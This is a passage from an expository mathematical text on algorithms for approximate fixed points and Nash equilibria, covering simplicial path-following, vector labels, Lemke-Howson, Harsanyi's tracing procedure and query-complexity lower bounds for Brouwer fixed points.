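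The long detour comes from labelling each point with the smallest coordinate that the map reduces. Van der Laan instead uses the coordinate that the map reduces most. With this rule, the variable-dimension method needs eight evaluations from (8, 3, 5) and ends in the cell whose centre is the equilibrium.

### Continuous deformation

Curtis Eaves published a method in 1972 that refines the grid without restarting. It stacks copies of the simplex, each with a finer grid than the one below, and fills the space between neighbouring levels with simplices that join the two grids. The path runs through this stack, crossing faces that carry all n labels. When one of these faces lies in a level, it is a completely labelled cell of that level's grid.

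At the lowest level D = 1, so the whole simplex is a single cell whose corners carry all n labels. This cell is the starting face. The bottom and sides of the stack have no other doors, so the path must continue. Each pair of levels contains finitely many simplices, so the path reaches every level after finitely many steps.

On an interval, the method becomes bisection when each grid is twice as fine as the last. For example, the map f(t) = cos t moves 0 to the right and 1 to the left. The path enters a triangle whose corners are 0 and 1 on the first level and 1/2 on the second. The map moves 1/2 to the right, so the path drops the corner 0 and crosses into the interval from 1/2 to 1 on the second level. The third level adds the grid point 3/4, which the map moves to the left, so the path continues into the interval from 1/2 to 3/4.

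In higher dimensions, the path can also turn back to a coarser level. This is useful when a coarse cell has all the labels but no fixed point nearby. From such a cell, a restart method must move across the fine grid, whereas the deformation method can return to larger cells and cover the same distance in fewer steps. *A Refinement Procedure for Computing Fixed Points Using Scarf's Primitive Sets* describes similar reversals in a version that uses primitive sets, characterizes the points where they occur, and shows that the procedure eventually moves forward again.

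The program stores the current simplex, whose n + 1 corners lie on two neighbouring levels, and the corners' labels. Eaves's construction at most halves the cell size from one level to the next. Van der Laan presents one that allows any whole-number factor, which the program can choose as it runs. In his tests on three model economies, choosing the factor this way took considerably less work than always halving, and about as many steps as the variable-dimension method. But these were easy cases, since the path never turned back to a coarser level. He also notes that the variable-dimension method is easier to program.

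### Vector labels

An integer label records only one coordinate that the map reduces. Vector labels, which Scarf also used, keep the whole movement f(v) - v of each corner v, and the search looks for a cell whose movements cancel:

Σ λ_i (f(v_i) - v_i) = 0

The answer is the weighted average x = Σ λ_i v_i of the cell's corners v₁, …, v_n, where the weights λ_i are nonnegative and sum to 1.

This point is an exact fixed point of an interpolated map F. F equals f at each grid point and is linear within each cell, so F(x) = Σ λ_i f(v_i). The cancellation condition means that F(x) = x. Since F is a continuous map from the simplex to itself, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that at least one cell passes the test.

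In rock-paper-scissors with D = 4, the central cell passes this test and gives the exact equilibrium because the game is symmetric. Rotating the three actions maps the cell to itself and rotates the movements in the same way, so the movements must cancel.

All the restart and deformation methods can use vector labels, but the program must then store a system of n linear equations as well as the cell, and do a linear-programming pivot for every new corner. The sandwich method also needs a pivot for each artificial point, which is one reason van der Laan prefers the variable-dimension method.

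The general error bound is better than for integer labels. Since x = Σ λ_i f(v_i), we have

f(x) - x = Σ λ_i (f(x) - f(v_i))

Each corner is within δ of x, so no coordinate of f(x) - x is larger than Lδ. Integer labels give a weaker bound of (n - 1)(L + 1)δ.

The improvement is greater if f is smooth enough that its derivative is also Lipschitz. The error bound for linear interpolation over a cell is then proportional to δ², so making the cells ten times smaller makes the bound a hundred times smaller. For f(t) = cos t, interpolating between 0.7 and 0.8 gives 0.7386, which is within 0.0006 of the fixed point. Interpolating between 0.73 and 0.74 reduces the error to about 0.000002.

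Romesh Saigal used this property to obtain quadratic convergence, in which the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each stage. This requires refining the grid by a larger factor each time, so repeatedly halving the cells is too slow. Saigal and Michael Todd showed that, close to a solution, a restart can reach the next cell in only n pivots if it uses the linear system from the previous cell.

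In van der Laan's tests on an economy with five goods, the variable-dimension method with vector labels needed 24 evaluations to bring supply and demand for every good to within 4% of each other. After 50 evaluations, the largest discrepancy was about 3 parts in 100 billion. It had fallen by a factor of more than a billion, while the cells had become 4,000 times smaller.

### Vector labels for games

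Nash's map has kinks where an action's gain is exactly 0. At an equilibrium that uses several actions, the gains of those actions are all 0, so the map isn't smooth there and vector labels can lose their advantage.

In one symmetric game, two players each choose action 1 or 2. Both get 0 if they choose the same action; otherwise, the one who chose action 1 gets 1 and the other gets 2. When the opponent plays action 1 with probability p, the expected payoffs are 1 - p for action 1 and 2p for action 2. These are equal in the symmetric equilibrium, so p is 1/3.

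With D = 10, Nash's map raises p = 0.3 by 0.0458 and lowers p = 0.4 by 0.0296. Interpolating between these points gives p = 0.361, which is further from the exact value, 1/3, than the midpoint 0.35 is. With D = 100, interpolation gives p = 0.3366. The error falls from 0.027 to 0.003, roughly in proportion to the cell size, not its square.

Geanakoplos's map, which maximizes the payoff minus the squared distance moved, works better with vector labels. In this game it changes p by (u₁ - u₂)/4 near the equilibrium. This change is linear in p, so interpolation is exact. At D = 10, the change is 0.025 at p = 0.3 and -0.05 at p = 0.4, and interpolating between them gives p = 1/3.

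The error is also 0 in other symmetric two-player games if the equilibrium uses all the actions and the cells near it are small enough. With more players, the payoffs are polynomials, so the error is not 0, but it still falls with the square of the cell size. Unused actions cause no kink at the equilibrium if they earn strictly less than the actions in use.

Vector labels can even use best replies, which jump too abruptly for integer labels. At each corner, choose any action that is best against that corner's strategy, and let f send the corner to always playing that action. The interpolated map F is still continuous, so some cell has a point x with F(x) = x. Every action in use at x is then a best reply at one of the cell's corners. If no deviation payoff varies by more than κ within the cell, each of these actions earns at least the best payoff at x minus 2κ. Therefore

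regret ≤ 2κ

In rock-paper-scissors, κ is at most 2/D, so regret is at most 4/D. Setting D = 400 therefore guarantees regret of at most 0.01, whereas the bounds for Nash's map with integer labels required D = 400,000 for the same guarantee.

Despite the small regret, the best reply to x may still be a distant corner of the simplex, so x need not be nearly fixed in the usual sense. Van der Laan warns that for maps of this kind the general error bound can stay as large as 1 on arbitrarily small cells. Van Maaren (1997) notes in *Pivoting Algorithms Based on Boolean Vector Labeling* that integer labels can imitate vector labels only with an enormous increase in dimension.

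## Games whose players have different strategy sets

A symmetric game always has an equilibrium in which every player uses the same mixed strategy, so we can search for one in a single simplex. If the players have different actions or payoffs, we have to vary each player's strategy separately. The search then takes place in a simplotope, the product of the players' simplices, where each point is a strategy profile.

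### The simplotope and its grid

For two players with two actions each, the simplotope is a square. If one player has three actions, the simplotope is a prism, the product of a triangle and a line segment. A player with n actions contributes n-1 dimensions, so the dimension of the simplotope is the total number of actions minus the number of players. In rock-paper-scissors, the search space is a triangle if both players must use the same strategy, but it has four dimensions if their strategies may differ.

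Interchangeable players can still share a simplex. A market with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, each with three actions, needs one triangle for the buyers and one for the sellers, which reduces the number of dimensions from twenty to four.

The regular grid carries over almost unchanged. To form a cell, we now make every move of every player once, in any order that keeps all coordinates nonnegative. With D = 1, each player's moves must come in their natural order, but different players' moves can be interleaved freely. In a prism, this leaves three orders, which give three tetrahedra. nLab's *product of simplices* describes these cells as staircases, which are paths of unit steps from one corner of a rectangular lattice to the opposite corner.

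If the simplotope has d dimensions, comparing volumes gives the number of cells:

D^d · d! / (the product of (n-1)! over all players)

For rock-paper-scissors with separate strategies for the two players, the subdivision has 6D⁴ cells. At D = 4, it has 1,536 cells and 225 grid points, compared with 16 cells and 15 grid points in the triangle.

For two players, we can avoid the simplotope by making the game symmetric. *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (von Stengel, 2021) credits this construction to Gale, Kuhn and Tucker. Suppose all of Ann's and Bob's payoffs are positive, which we can ensure by adding a constant. In the new game, each player may choose any action from Ann's list or Bob's. If they choose from different lists, they receive Ann's and Bob's original payoffs for those actions. If they choose from the same list, both get 0. A symmetric equilibrium must use both lists,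 because the best response to an opponent who used only Ann's actions would be one of Bob's, and vice versa. Rescaling the probabilities on each list to sum to 1 gives an equilibrium of the original game. The simplex of mixed strategies in the new game has one dimension more than the simplotope.

### Labels that name a player and an action

Van der Laan and Talman extended their variable-dimension method to the simplotope in *On the Computation of Fixed Points in the Product Space* (1982). The extended method can start from any point and builds the triangulation around that point. McKelvey and McLennan described a version that starts at a corner. Gambit, a software package for game theory, uses a method from this family.

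Each grid point gets one label, which names a player and an action. Of all the players' actions, it is the one whose probability Nash's map reduces most. As in the simplex, an unused action can never be the label.

A d-dimensional cell has only d + 1 corners, but the number of labels is d plus the number of players, so with two or more players no cell can have every label. The method therefore stops when a cell has all the labels of one player.

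This is enough because each label marks the probability that falls most in the whole profile. If a small cell has all of Ann's labels, the usual argument shows that the map hardly changes any of her probabilities there. At a corner with one of her labels, no other player's probability falls by more than the labelled one, so the other players' probabilities hardly change either.

The path begins at the profile where everyone plays their first action. Its label must be some player's action 1, and the method then lets that player use action 2 as well. The method keeps a list of the labels collected so far, which always consists of the first few actions of each player. Each player may use their listed actions and the next one. The path stays within the face of the simplotope that these allowed actions span, and it crosses doors that carry exactly the collected labels. When a new label appears,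 the method adds it to the list and allows the label's player one more action, which raises the dimension by one. If that player has no actions left, the search ends. If the path reaches a side where a player no longer uses their last allowed action, it drops a dimension.

A game from Herings and van den Elzen (1998), in *Computation of the Nash Equilibrium Selected by the Tracing Procedure*, shows the steps. Each entry gives Ann's payoff, then Bob's:

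| | Bob: action 1 | Bob: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: action 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Ann: action 2 | 1, 4 | 4, 0 |

We can write a profile as the two probabilities of action 2, Ann's first. The only equilibrium is then (1/3, 1/4). With D = 5, the search evaluates seven grid points:

| Grid point | Ann's largest fall | Bob's largest fall | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.667 | Bob 1 |
| (0, 0.2) | 0 | 0.492 | Bob 1 |
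| (0, 0.4) | 0.375 | 0.327 | Ann 1 |
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0.259 | 0.195 | Ann 1 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.008 | 0.312 | Bob 1 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.159 | 0.055 | Ann 1 |
| (0.4, 0.2) | 0.030 | 0.015 | Ann 2 |

At first only Bob may change his strategy, so the path runs along one side of the square. When the label Ann 1 appears, the path turns into the interior. It stops in the cell with corners (0.2, 0.2), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2), where both of Ann's labels are present and Bob 2 is missing. This cell contains the equilibrium. At the cell's centre, Ann's regret is 0.044 and Bob's is 0.

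On the grid with D = 4, the same search ends in a cell where Bob's labels are complete instead. McKelvey and McLennan point out that such a change causes trouble for restart methods. After a restart near the previous answer, there may be no nearby cell that is complete for the same player, and the path can run out to the boundary before returning. They suggest that continuous deformation might avoid this, and so might the method of Garcia, Lemke and Lüthi, which puts the whole game into a single simplex. In 1996 they knew of little evidence comparing these methods on games.

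Van der Laan, Talman and van der Heyden later removed the condition on boundary labels in *Simplicial Variable Dimension Algorithms for Solving the Nonlinear Complementarity Problem* (1987). In equilibrium, an unused action may be worse than the best one, and general labels can represent this directly. The path can then move in fewer dimensions along the boundary as well as in the interior.

### One label for each player

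Comparing the falls of different players makes the path depend on the units of their payoffs. In the example, doubling Bob's payoffs does not change the equilibrium but raises his fall at (0, 0.4) to 0.424, so the label there changes to Bob 1 and the path continues along the side. Haake and Su object that such labels require comparing the utilities of different people. This objection matters little to someone who only wants an equilibrium, since the method works in any units.

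Their own algorithm gives each grid point a list of labels, one for each player. A player's label is the action whose probability falls most under Geanakoplos's map, which penalizes large moves. With two players, the list 21 means action 2 for the first and action 1 for the second. A cell is complete when its corners all have different lists and every action of every player appears in at least one list.

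Haake and Su show that such a cell exists by using the fact that each list corresponds to a corner of the simplotope. If every grid point is moved to the corner for its list, some cells keep a positive volume, by a lemma of De Loera, Peterson and Su. A cell whose labels lacked one of Ann's actions would be flattened into a side of the simplotope and have no volume. By the lemma, the number of cells that keep a positive volume is at least the number of corners minus the dimension, which is two for a square and three for a prism. Several complete cells may therefore belong to a single equilibrium.

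The user fixes the path by choosing a chain of faces. The chain starts with a corner, followed by an edge that contains it, a two-dimensional face that contains the edge, and so on up to the whole simplotope. A door must carry two different lists from the chain's edge, three from its two-dimensional face, and so on. The search solves each face in turn, as the basic method does in a simplex, and sometimes must return to a smaller face.

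A complete cell of a face is an approximate equilibrium of a restricted game in which players may use only the actions that span the face. Each step up the chain adds an action for one player.

#### Two firms

Haake and Su's first example is the duopoly with unit costs of 9 and 3, where the firms produce 5 and 11 units in equilibrium. Haake and Su write the price as α - βq, where q is total output, so α is 30 and β is 1 in this example. In units of α/β, the equilibrium is (1/6, 11/30).

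Each firm has two extreme actions, producing nothing or producing 30, and every other output is a mixture of them. A firm's label is 1 if it produces less than its best reply and 2 if it produces more. The path starts with both firms at 0, and at first only firm 1's output changes. Firm 1's label changes between outputs of 9 and 12, because its best reply to firm 2 producing 0 is 10.5. The path enters the square there and follows firm 1's best replies as firm 2's output rises. It stops when firm 2's label also changes.

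On a grid of tenths, Haake and Su report a final cell with corners (3, 12), (6, 12) and (6, 9), which contains the equilibrium. This result is somewhat sensitive to how ties are broken, because several grid points lie exactly on a firm's best-reply line. If we break every tie in favour of the lower label, as their formula does, and cut all the squares along the same diagonal, the search ends in the neighbouring cell with corners (6, 9), (9, 9) and (6, 12), and the equilibrium lies just outside that cell.

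#### A game with three equilibria

In their second example, Ann has three actions and Bob has two:

| | Bob: action 1 | Bob: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: action 1 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: action 2 | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Ann: action 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 1 |

The game has three equilibria:

- P: both play action 1
- Q: Ann plays (2/5, 3/5, 0) and Bob plays (2/3, 1/3)
- R: Ann plays (0, 1/3, 2/3) and Bob plays (1/2, 1/2)

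Suppose the chain starts with Ann at action 3 and Bob at action 2, and then gives Ann all her actions before Bob gets his action 1. Action 3 is Ann's best reply to Bob's action 2, so nothing happens until Bob can move. He then shifts toward action 1, where his payoff is 2 instead of 1. When he reaches (1/2, 1/2), Ann's actions 2 and 3 tie. She shifts toward action 2 until Bob's actions tie as well, and the path ends at R.

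If the chain adds Bob's action 1 first, he switches to it at once. The chain then adds Ann's action 1, which earns her 2 against Bob's action 1, while her action 3 earns 0, so the path moves to P. Adding Ann's action 2 changes nothing, because it earns her only 1 at P.

So even from the same starting corner, the order in which we admit the actions determines whether we reach P or R. Haake and Su report that no chain leads to Q.

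### The Lemke-Howson algorithm

For two players with finitely many actions, the Lemke-Howson algorithm is better than either method because it gives an exact answer. Its labels mark the actions that are unused or are best replies. All the labels are present at an equilibrium and also at the artificial starting profile, where neither player plays any action, so every action is unused. The user chooses one label that the algorithm may drop.

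In the two-by-two game above, Herings and Peeters (2006), in *Homotopy Methods to Compute Equilibria in Game Theory*, let the label of Ann's action 1 go missing. The path then takes four steps:

1. Ann starts to play action 1. Bob's best reply is action 2, so that action has its label twice, once for being unused and once for being a best reply.
2. Bob can therefore start to play action 2. Ann's best reply to it is action 2, which now has its label twice.
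3. Ann shifts probability to action 2 until Bob's two actions tie, when she plays it with probability 1/3. Bob's action 1 becomes a best reply while still unused.
4. Bob shifts probability to action 1 until Ann's two actions tie, when he plays it with probability 3/4. Ann's action 1 is a best reply again, so all the labels are present.

At each step only one player moves, and the duplicate label determines which player. Games with ties need an extra rule to keep the next step unique.

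Against a single opponent, expected payoffs are linear in that opponent's probabilities. The points where two actions tie therefore lie on straight lines or flat surfaces, and a computer can find where these meet by solving linear equations. If the payoffs are whole numbers or fractions, so are the resulting probabilities. With three players, expected payoffs depend on products of two opponents' probabilities, so the lines become curves. Rosenmüller and Wilson independently extended the algorithm to such games in 1971, but McKelvey and McLennan knew of no computer program that followed the curved path.

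| | Lemke-Howson | Van der Laan and Talman | Haake and Su |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | two | any number | any number |
| Payoff in the player's own strategy | linear | linear, if the labels use Nash's map | concave |
| Answer | exact | approximate | approximate |
| Complete when | all labels are present | one player's labels are present | every player's labels are present |
| User chooses | the missing label | the starting point | the chain of faces |

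The exact algorithm can also compute approximate fixed points of maps unrelated to two-player games. McLennan and Tourky (2005), in *From Imitation Games to Kakutani*, build a small game from the points x₁, …, x_m at which they have already evaluated a map f. Both players choose one of these points. The first wants to be close to the image f(x_j) of the second player's choice, and the second wants to copy the first. The next point, x_{m+1}, is the average of the images weighted by the second player's equilibrium probabilities. The points played with positive probability are always those nearest to x_{m+1}, so the new point is an average of the images of its nearest neighbours. As the points accumulate, the neighbours get closer, and any limit is a fixed point.

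This procedure needs no triangulation. For f(t) = cos t, starting at 0, it gives 1, 0.540, 0.770, 0.718 and 0.744, and the fixed point is about 0.739.

### Which equilibria a path can reach

An interval shows why some equilibria are out of reach. Suppose two players each get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. If both play action 2 with the same probability p, the equilibria are p = 0, 1/2 and 1. Nash's map pushes p away from 1/2, so the labels from left to right are

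1, 2, 2, 2, …, 1, 1, 1, 2

The labels change from 1 to 2 near both ends and from 2 to 1 at the middle equilibrium. A search from either end stops at the first change it reaches, which is always the one near that end. Starting near the middle doesn't help, because a grid point just above 1/2 has label 1, and the variable-dimension method then shifts probability from action 1 to action 2, away from the middle. McKelvey and McLennan warn more generally that a restart close to an equilibrium may end at a different one.

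In higher dimensions, the index of an equilibrium, which is +1 or -1, records the same difference in direction. If a two-player game has no ties that make the path ambiguous, the two ends of every Lemke-Howson path have opposite indices. The artificial profile has index -1, so a path from it ends at an equilibrium with index +1. The artificial profile pairs with one equilibrium and the other equilibria pair with each other, so the number of equilibria is odd.

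In the three-by-two game, P and R have index +1 and Q has index -1, so no Lemke-Howson path from the artificial profile leads to Q. But we can reach Q by starting from an equilibrium we have already found. If we allow the label of Bob's action 2 to be missing, the path from the artificial profile ends at R, so P and Q must be the two ends of another path. From P, Bob shifts toward action 2 until his strategy is (2/3, 1/3), where Ann's actions 1 and 2 tie. Ann then shifts toward action 2 until her strategy is (2/5, 3/5, 0), where Bob's actions tie and the path ends at Q.

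Even this doesn't always find every equilibrium. Robert Wilson constructed a game with three actions per player in which every choice of missing label leads from the artificial profile to the same equilibrium. The game's other two equilibria are connected only to each other. One of those two must have index +1, so the index is not the only obstacle. Small changes to the payoffs don't remove the problem. According to McKelvey and McLennan, Lloyd Shapley showed that altering a game can change which equilibria are connected without changing the equilibria themselves, but he gave no general way to connect them all.

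### Following Harsanyi's tracing procedure

When a game has several equilibria, the choice of a missing label or a chain of faces has no meaning for the players, so it gives them no reason to play the equilibrium that the path reaches. John Harsanyi's tracing procedure, part of the theory of equilibrium selection he developed with Reinhard Selten, starts from beliefs instead. All players share a prior, a strategy profile that describes what they initially expect of each other. A number t then rises from 0 to 1. At each t, every player chooses a best reply, assuming that the others follow their actual strategies with probability t and the prior with probability 1 - t. At t = 0 everyone replies to the prior, and at t = 1 the strategies form an equilibrium of the game.

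For example, suppose two players get 2 each if they both choose action 1, 1 each if they both choose action 2, and 0 otherwise. Action 1 is the better choice against an opponent who plays it with probability above 1/3. If the prior gives action 1 a probability above 1/3, both players choose it at t = 0, and its advantage grows as t rises, so they end up at action 1. If the prior gives it less than 1/3, they end up at action 2.

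Harsanyi proved that for almost every game, a given prior leads along a unique path to a single equilibrium, but his proof gave no way to compute the path. With two players, an algorithm by van den Elzen and Talman follows it exactly, up to a change of coordinates. With more players the path is curved, and Herings and van den Elzen approximate it using the simplicial method.

They add t as an extra dimension and triangulate the product of [0, 1] and the simplotope. They compute the payoff of every action at each grid point and interpolate these payoffs linearly inside each cell. They then follow a path of points where every action a player uses has that player's highest interpolated payoff. The path begins at t = 0 with the players' best replies to the prior, so the user doesn't choose a starting corner, and it always reaches t = 1. If no payoff varies by more than ε/2 within a cell, the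 final profile is an ε-equilibrium.

In the two-by-two game whose equilibrium is (1/3, 1/4), if the prior is (1/2, 1/4), again written as probabilities of action 2, Bob's best reply to it is action 1. Ann's actions tie against the prior, but action 1 becomes better as soon as she gives any weight to what Bob actually does. Both players therefore choose action 1 until t = 1/3. There Bob's actions tie, and he raises the probability of action 2 to 1/4, which makes Ann's actions tie too. From then on she plays action 2 with probability (3t - 1)/(6t), which reaches 1/3 at t = 1. On a grid with only three values of t and three of each probability, the algorithm passes through 13 faces of cells and ends exactly at the equilibrium.

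Herings and van den Elzen prove that as the cells shrink, the entire computed path approaches the path that the tracing procedure defines. Most convergence results for simplicial methods concern only the final cell, which would not be enough here because a computed path that strayed could end near the wrong equilibrium. In the exceptional games where the tracing procedure's path branches, the algorithm follows one branch to an approximate equilibrium.

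## How many function evaluations the method needs

A search costs the number of labels it computes times the work for each label.

### The work for one label

To label a grid point, a program evaluates the map there, which requires computing one vector of deviation payoffs. Moving to the next cell takes only an addition and a subtraction for each coordinate. In a two-player game with n actions per player, computing the deviation payoffs takes about n² multiplications, or 9 in rock-paper-scissors. Games with many players require far more.

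In a symmetric game with P players and A actions, a player's payoff depends only on their own action and on how many opponents choose each action. There are C(P+A-2, P-1) ways to distribute P-1 opponents over A actions. As *Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs* explains, a table with one payoff for each action and each distribution of opponents therefore has

A · C(P+A-2, P-1)

entries. The game in which three players each pick 1, 2 or 3 needs 3 · C(4, 2) = 18. With 100 players and 5 actions, the table has 5 · C(103, 99) = 22,106,375 entries. Listing one player's payoff for every combination of individual choices would take 5¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10⁷⁰.

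Let c = (c₁, …, c_A) be the numbers of opponents choosing each action, and let v_a(c) be the payoff of action a against them. The deviation payoff is

u_a(x) = Σ v_a(c) · (P-1)!/(c₁! … c_A!) · x₁^c₁ … x_A^c_A

where the sum runs over all possible c. Everything after v_a(c) is the probability of c, which does not depend on a, so a program can compute it once and use it for every action. It can also store the factorials in advance. But each label still requires a pass through all 22 million entries.

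### How long the path can be

The path never enters a cell twice, so it visits at most D^(n-1) cells of full dimension, which is 100 million with five actions and D = 100. A program that saves its labels evaluates the map at most once at each of the 4.6 million grid points. In the 100-player game, evaluating the map at all these points would still take about 10¹⁴ multiplications.

By the earlier error bound, D = (n-1)(L+1)/η guarantees that the map changes no coordinate of the answer by more than η, where L is the map's Lipschitz constant. Each further decimal digit of accuracy multiplies this D by 10 and the number of cells by 10^(n-1), which is 10,000 for five actions.

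Most paths are much shorter than this. With three actions, the path follows the border between the points labeled 1 and those labeled 2. The map determines where this border lies, and a finer grid only traces it more closely. So if the border is a simple curve, as in rock-paper-scissors, doubling D roughly doubles the length of the search, even though it quadruples the number of cells.

With more actions, the path follows a curve where the regions with labels 1 to n-1 meet. We can estimate the path's length by counting the cells that a straight line crosses. The walls between cells lie where the sum of some run of consecutive coordinates, not including the first, is a multiple of 1/D. There are n(n-1)/2 such runs, and a straight line crosses at most about D walls for each run. With five actions and D = 100, the line crosses at most about 1,000 cells.

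The border need not be anywhere near straight, however. The following labels for D = 6 satisfy the boundary condition:

```
      1
     1 1
    2 2 1
   2 1 1 1
  2 2 2 2 1
 2 1 1 1 1 1
2 2 2 2 2 2 3
```

The 1s and 2s interlock like the teeth of two combs, so the border between them runs back and forth across the triangle. The path enters on the left side, below the second row, and visits 31 of the 36 cells. Only the last of these has label 3. With the same pattern, the path visits D² - D + 1 of the D² cells for any even D. At D = 100, that is 9,901 out of 10,000.

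A continuous map can produce these labels if it reduces only the labelled coordinate at each grid point and is interpolated within the cells. Neighbouring points then often move in different directions, so a map with a moderate Lipschitz constant can move them only a little. Every point is therefore nearly fixed, and a program that checks the distance moved, or the regret, at each step might be able to stop long before the path ends.

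Long paths don't require such a contrived pattern. McKelvey and McLennan cite a 1982 result by Michael Todd, who proved an exponential lower bound for path-following on triangulations even when the underlying problem is affine (linear plus a constant). In 1996, they knew of no comparable result for the Lemke-Howson algorithm on two-player games. Ten years later, Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel constructed games on which the algorithm's number of steps grows exponentially with the number of actions.

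### Finding the cell without following the path

We can find the completely labelled cell in the comb example without tracing the whole border. The door-counting argument that proves Sperner's lemma works for any region made up of cells. If the region's boundary has an odd number of doors, the region contains an odd number of completely labelled cells, and therefore at least one.

Suppose we cut the triangle along its fourth row, which has labels 2, 1, 1, 1. The upper part has two doors on its boundary, one on the left side and one on the cut. The lower part has only the door on the cut, so it must contain a completely labelled cell. We can ignore the upper part and cut the lower part again. At D = 100, repeated cutting requires several hundred labels, including those on the boundary of the triangle, while following the path requires nearly all 5,151.

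*Matching Algorithmic Bounds for Finding a Brouwer Fixed Point* (Chen and Deng, 2008) gives a method of this kind for a cube of any dimension d. Each cut requires evaluating the function on a (d-1)-dimensional slice. The pieces shrink so quickly that the first few cuts account for most of the evaluations, and a grid with N points along each side needs at most 7N^(d-1) evaluations once N is large enough.

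They then applied this to continuous maps F from the cube [0,1]^d to itself, measuring distance by the largest difference in any coordinate. If F(x) - x has Lipschitz constant M, about 8(M/ε)^(d-1) evaluations are enough to find a point that F moves by at most ε. A simplex for n actions has dimension d = n-1, so the exponent is n-2, whereas the number of cells that Scarf's path might visit grows with exponent n-1. For three actions, the number of evaluations therefore grows in proportion to 1/ε, and the number of cells in proportion to 1/ε².

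### Lower bounds for methods that only evaluate the map

Scarf conjectured that the running time of his algorithm was typically polynomial in the number of variables, according to the abstract of *Exponential lower bounds for finding Brouwer fixed points*, a 1987 conference paper. The paper proves that in the worst case, any method that learns about the map only by evaluating it, including Scarf's, needs a number of steps exponential in both the number of digits of accuracy and the number of variables.

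Michael Hirsch, Christos Papadimitriou and Stephen Vavasis published the full result in 1989. Attias and colleagues state it for maps from the cube [0,1]^d to itself with a fixed Lipschitz constant, again measuring distance by the largest coordinate difference. Finding an ε-approximate fixed point can take (1/ε)^Ω(d) evaluations, where Ω(d) means at least some constant times d. In two dimensions, Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis also found an algorithm that matched their lower bound. In higher dimensions, a gap remained between the lower bound's exponent of d-2 and the upper bound's exponent of d. Chen and Deng closed it by proving that both exponents are d-1 in any fixed dimension.

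#### The hidden path

Chen and Deng's lower bound comes from a game of hide and seek. One player hides a path in a d-dimensional grid with N points along each side, and the seeker knows only where the path starts. The seeker names a grid point and learns whether it is on the path. If it is, the hider also reveals the path from its start to just beyond that point. The seeker wins by finding the other end.

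A hider can do best by not choosing the path in advance. The grid can be viewed as a stack of layers, with the revealed part of the path ending in one of them. The hider answers "no" to every question about later layers and plays the same game, with one dimension fewer, inside the current layer. When the seeker has asked too many questions about that layer, the hider extends the path to a later layer that has had few questions so far. With only (N/256)^(d-1) questions, the seeker can ask too many about fewer than an eighth of the layers, so a suitable one always remains. When the questions run out, many possible endpoints are still consistent with all the answers.

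Each hidden path corresponds to a map whose only fixed point is at the path's end. Outside a thin pipe around the path, the map moves every point toward the known start, so its values there don't show where the path goes. Computing the map at any grid point takes at most two questions about the path. A method that found fixed points with too few evaluations would therefore let the seeker win.

These maps move every point only a short distance, at most about 2d times the allowed error ε at the grid points. The search is hard because almost every point narrowly fails the test for an approximate fixed point.

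The constants in the two bounds are very different. For d = 4 (five actions), M = 1 and ε = 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million), Chen and Deng's theorem guarantees only that some map requires at least 127 evaluations, while its upper bound is about 9 · 10¹⁸. Both bounds grow about eightfold each time ε halves, but the theorem doesn't rule out a practical method at this accuracy.

Choosing points at random does not improve the growth rate. Chen and Deng report that Xi Chen and Shang-Hua Teng proved a lower bound of order N^(d-1) for randomized methods on the grid. For quantum algorithms, the known lower bound is of order N^((d-1)/2) and the known upper bound is of order N^(d/2).

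#### Coarse answers in high dimensions

Chen and Deng's bound is weak when the dimension d is high and ε is not small, because its constants shrink as d grows. Aviad Rubinstein covered this case in 2016. He also considered maps from the cube [0,1]^d to itself with a fixed Lipschitz constant, but measured distance by the root mean square of the coordinate differences. He showed that finding an approximate fixed point can take 2^Ω(d) evaluations, even for some accuracy that stays fixed as d grows.

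Attias and colleagues transfer this bound to the Euclidean unit ball. They shrink the cube until it fits inside the ball, and extend the map by first sending each point of the ball to the nearest point of the cube. The extended map has no fixed points outside the cube, so the search is no easier. The same construction puts a cube inside a simplex, so Chen and Deng's growth rate also applies there for a fixed number of actions. In *Discrete fixed points*, Deng studies Sperner labellings and discrete versions of Brouwer's theorem together, for algorithms that can only query individual points.

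*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) uses a Brouwer lower bound to prove a lower bound for problems in which some variables minimize a function while others maximize it. The min-max bound applies when ε shrinks like one over a polynomial in d. For constant ε, a method with d^O(1/ε) queries might still exist, whereas Rubinstein's result rules out such a method for fixed points.

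### Why games may be easier than arbitrary maps

All these lower bounds assume that the method knows nothing about the map except its Lipschitz constant and the values it has computed. For a game, however, a limited number of values determines the whole map. In rock-paper-scissors, the deviation payoffs at the three corners of the triangle are the three columns of the payoff table, so after three evaluations a program could calculate every other value of the map from those columns.

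With more players, each deviation payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities, and its values at enough well-chosen points determine its coefficients. The game with 100 players and five actions needs about 4.4 million such points. The hard part is then computing an equilibrium from the known payoffs, and query bounds do not limit how quickly an algorithm can do that. Results about the complexity class PPAD address the difficulty of this computation.

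Several algorithms use the payoffs in ways that an evaluation-only method cannot. The following running times, collected by Attias and colleagues, are for games with a fixed number of players, n actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1:

| Method | Time to find an ε-equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Check every point of a fine grid | (1/ε)^O(n) |
| Solve the equilibrium conditions with a general algorithm for polynomial equations and inequalities | log(1/ε) · n^O(n) |
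| Lipton and Markakis's algebraic method | 2^O(n) times a polynomial in log(1/ε) |
| Check all strategies that mix only a few actions | n^O(log n/ε²) |

O(n) means at most some constant times n, and the algebraic method's time also depends polynomially on the length of the payoffs. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta devised the last method. It works because every such game has an ε-equilibrium in which each player chooses with equal probability from a short list of actions, possibly with repeats, whose length is proportional to log n/ε². For a fixed ε, the method's time grows more slowly than any exponential function of n. Chen and colleagues give this as a reason why equilibria might have been easier to compute than fixed points in general.

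It also helps if f is a contraction. For contractions on [0,1]^k, with distance measured by the largest coordinate difference, Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2024) proved in *Computing a Fixed Point of Contraction Maps in Polynomial Queries* that O(k log(1/ε)) evaluations are enough. Applying f repeatedly also converges, but slowly if the contraction factor is close to 1, whereas their bound doesn't depend on this factor.

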